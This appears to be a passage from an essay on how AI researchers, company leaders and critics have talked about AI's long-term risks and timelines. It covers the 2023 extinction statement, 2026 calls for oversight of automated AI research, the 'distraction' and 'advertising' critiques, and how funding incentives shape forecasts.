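The same month, many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability, so people could sign it whether they expected HLMI in 2030 or 2080, and even if they disagreed about what to do. The signatures are good evidence that concern had become respectable, but they reveal little about what any signatory expected.

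In 2026 the statements became more specific. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development, both within the industry and between countries.

The same month, Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked governments to oversee AI research itself. According to the Greek site Infocom, they warned that if AI systems take over building better ones, years of progress could happen within months or less. They cited Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only general supervision, up from 1% in March. They proposed auditors inside the leading companies, mandatory reporting of how much research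 is automated, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow.

One of the authors was Eric Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel 17 years earlier. In 2009 he and Selman had reported that the experts doubted an intelligence explosion would happen and that some wanted to reassure the public. In 2026 he and his co-authors still called it uncertain, because shortages of hardware, the difficulty of automating everything or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. But they wanted emergency plans ready before it began. So apart from expecting faster progress, Horvitz and his co-authors treated uncertainty as a reason to prepare, where the panel had treated low probability as a reason to reassure. (The 2009 report gave the panel's views, which may not have been exactly his.)

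Leaders' expectations did not all move in the same direction. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. We can learn little from this without knowing how much progress he had expected. He could also be disappointed with the past year's progress and still think the next few years will be dangerous.

### Distraction and advertising

Critics of these warnings make two complaints. One is that talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones, as Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* a few weeks after AI100's report came out. They described a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared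 in the records used to train the program.

That kind of harm doesn't require a superintelligent machine, or even a very good one. Crawford and Calo also criticised researchers who dismissed runaway AI because the field was too young, yet supported putting largely untested systems into hospitals and courts. If the technology was so immature that superintelligence was absurd, it was presumably also too immature to help decide who goes to prison.

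Others have since made the same complaint. In 2023 Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about something further off. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that the journalist Alex Reisner found the same habit among scientists at a recent NeurIPS (as NIPS is now called). Reisner noted that Bengio worried about AI swaying public opinion in the future without mentioning the fake videos that already do so. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told the same conference that she kept hearing about "mass unemployment versus human extinction" but little about problems like chatbot addiction.

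Critics who say that talk of future AI risks distracts from present harms may be right about where attention goes, but neglecting present harms doesn't make future ones less likely. The same charge can also be made against other concerns. In 2017 Andrew Ng complained that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the loss of jobs, which he thought was the serious problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Other critics would say that talk of job losses also distracts from what algorithms already do to defendants and patients.

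The other complaint is that the warnings are a kind of advertising. A company that says its next model might be too dangerous to release is also saying it will be extremely powerful. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes an industry that thrives on overpromising and argues that institutes that study AI hazards help spread its exaggerated claims. Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer (the network design behind ChatGPT), said in 2023 that talk of models causing an extinction was "detached from the reality" of what they could do.

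Advertising can explain why a company would publicise a danger, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from. Wiener had no model to sell in 1960, nor did Russell when he pressed his colleagues about what would happen if they succeeded. And Gomez is not a neutral judge, since he runs an AI company, Cohere, whose customers might be put off by talk of extinction. (Hinton had invested in it, and said he had no plans to withdraw his money.)

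### How forecasts attract support

The sociology of expectations studies how people use claims about the future to win money, allies and attention in the present. A forecast can matter a great deal even if it turns out to be false, because by then people may already have used it to raise money for a laboratory or persuade a government to write a strategy.

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws mainly on the history of AI since 1955 and on interviews with 25 UK specialists about the years 2017 to 2019. The specialists said that hype could harm their research because it led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to convince investors and secure funds. Some were "romantic" researchers who wanted to advance the science of AI in the traditional way, while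 others treated the hype as an opportunity and often tailored their proposals to what the government wanted to fund.

The sample is small and comes from one country, but the admission is believable because it doesn't flatter the people who made it. Honest people could easily end up in this position. Suppose Ana expects her program to translate 60% of difficult legal sentences within three years. Her rivals expect the same but promise 80%. The funder knows that applicants exaggerate, so it reduces every promise by a quarter. It correctly reads the rivals' 80% as 60%, but would read an honest 60% from Ana as 45%. So Ana writes 80% too. The funder discounts her figure, but a journalist who reads her proposal might take it literally.

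The promises that Galanos's specialists described were mostly about the short term. A grant pays for three or four years of work, so it rewards researchers for promising useful results within that time and gives them no reason to discuss a machine that might exist in 2060. Mentioning such a machine may remind funders of the AI winters or frighten the public. This would lead researchers to overpromise on applications and stay quiet about HLMI, which is roughly the combination in the AI100 report.

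Galanos also argues that after a disappointment, hype moves from one group of people to another, sometimes because researchers rename their techniques and sometimes because people without technical training take up the subject. This may be why figures such as Musk and Hawking dominated the public debate of the mid-2010s. Specialists had largely left that debate to outsiders, and could then dismiss the warnings as outsiders' views.

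### What it paid people to say

Money, staff, laws and reputation gave people reasons to describe AI's risks and timelines in certain ways, and those reasons changed as AI improved. In 2016, academic researchers wanted the public to welcome their applications and governments to avoid regulating them clumsily. Saying that dangerous AI was far off helped with both. The AI100 panel also asked for more public and private funding to study AI's social effects, and some of its members might have expected to receive some of that funding.

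Warnings could attract support too. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to keep AI beneficial for humanity, with $1 billion in pledged funding. Researchers were already scarce, and in 2017 Ng called talent the scarcest resource. A company that presents its work as both momentous and responsible probably finds it easier to hire people who would otherwise stay at a university. Later, leaders of large companies could also benefit from asking for regulation, because their companies could afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than new competitors could.

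In 2005, a researcher who predicted human-level AI risked their reputation by sounding like the people blamed for the last AI winter. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a prominent researcher who warned of catastrophe could expect interviews and invitations to advise governments. Employment also affected what researchers said publicly. Hinton said he retired from Google so that he could speak more freely, and Mitchell was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade there, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models.

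Someone who benefits from making a claim may still believe it. Anonymous answers are a better check on belief because they bring neither funding nor fame. In Etzioni's poll, 92.5% of the fellows who replied chose "more than 25 years" or "never" for when superintelligence would arrive. So researchers who told the public it was far off were probably saying what they and most of their colleagues believed.

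The anonymous answers give less support to the stronger reassurances. In Etzioni's poll, three-quarters of the fellows said that superintelligence would come eventually. Six months later, the AI100 panel wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. The panel was thinking of robots from films, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other, but the public could easily have concluded that experts thought machines would never surpass people. The poll suggests that experts' public caution about dates was sincere, but that some were more reassuring in public than their colleagues' anonymous answers justified.

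In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Most of these researchers had no model to advertise, and the survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, so the concern isn't just something companies made up to sell their products. But when University College London asked researchers open questions the same year, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Companies and journalists may have helped put extinction at the centre of the debate, though most researchers would have started with something else.
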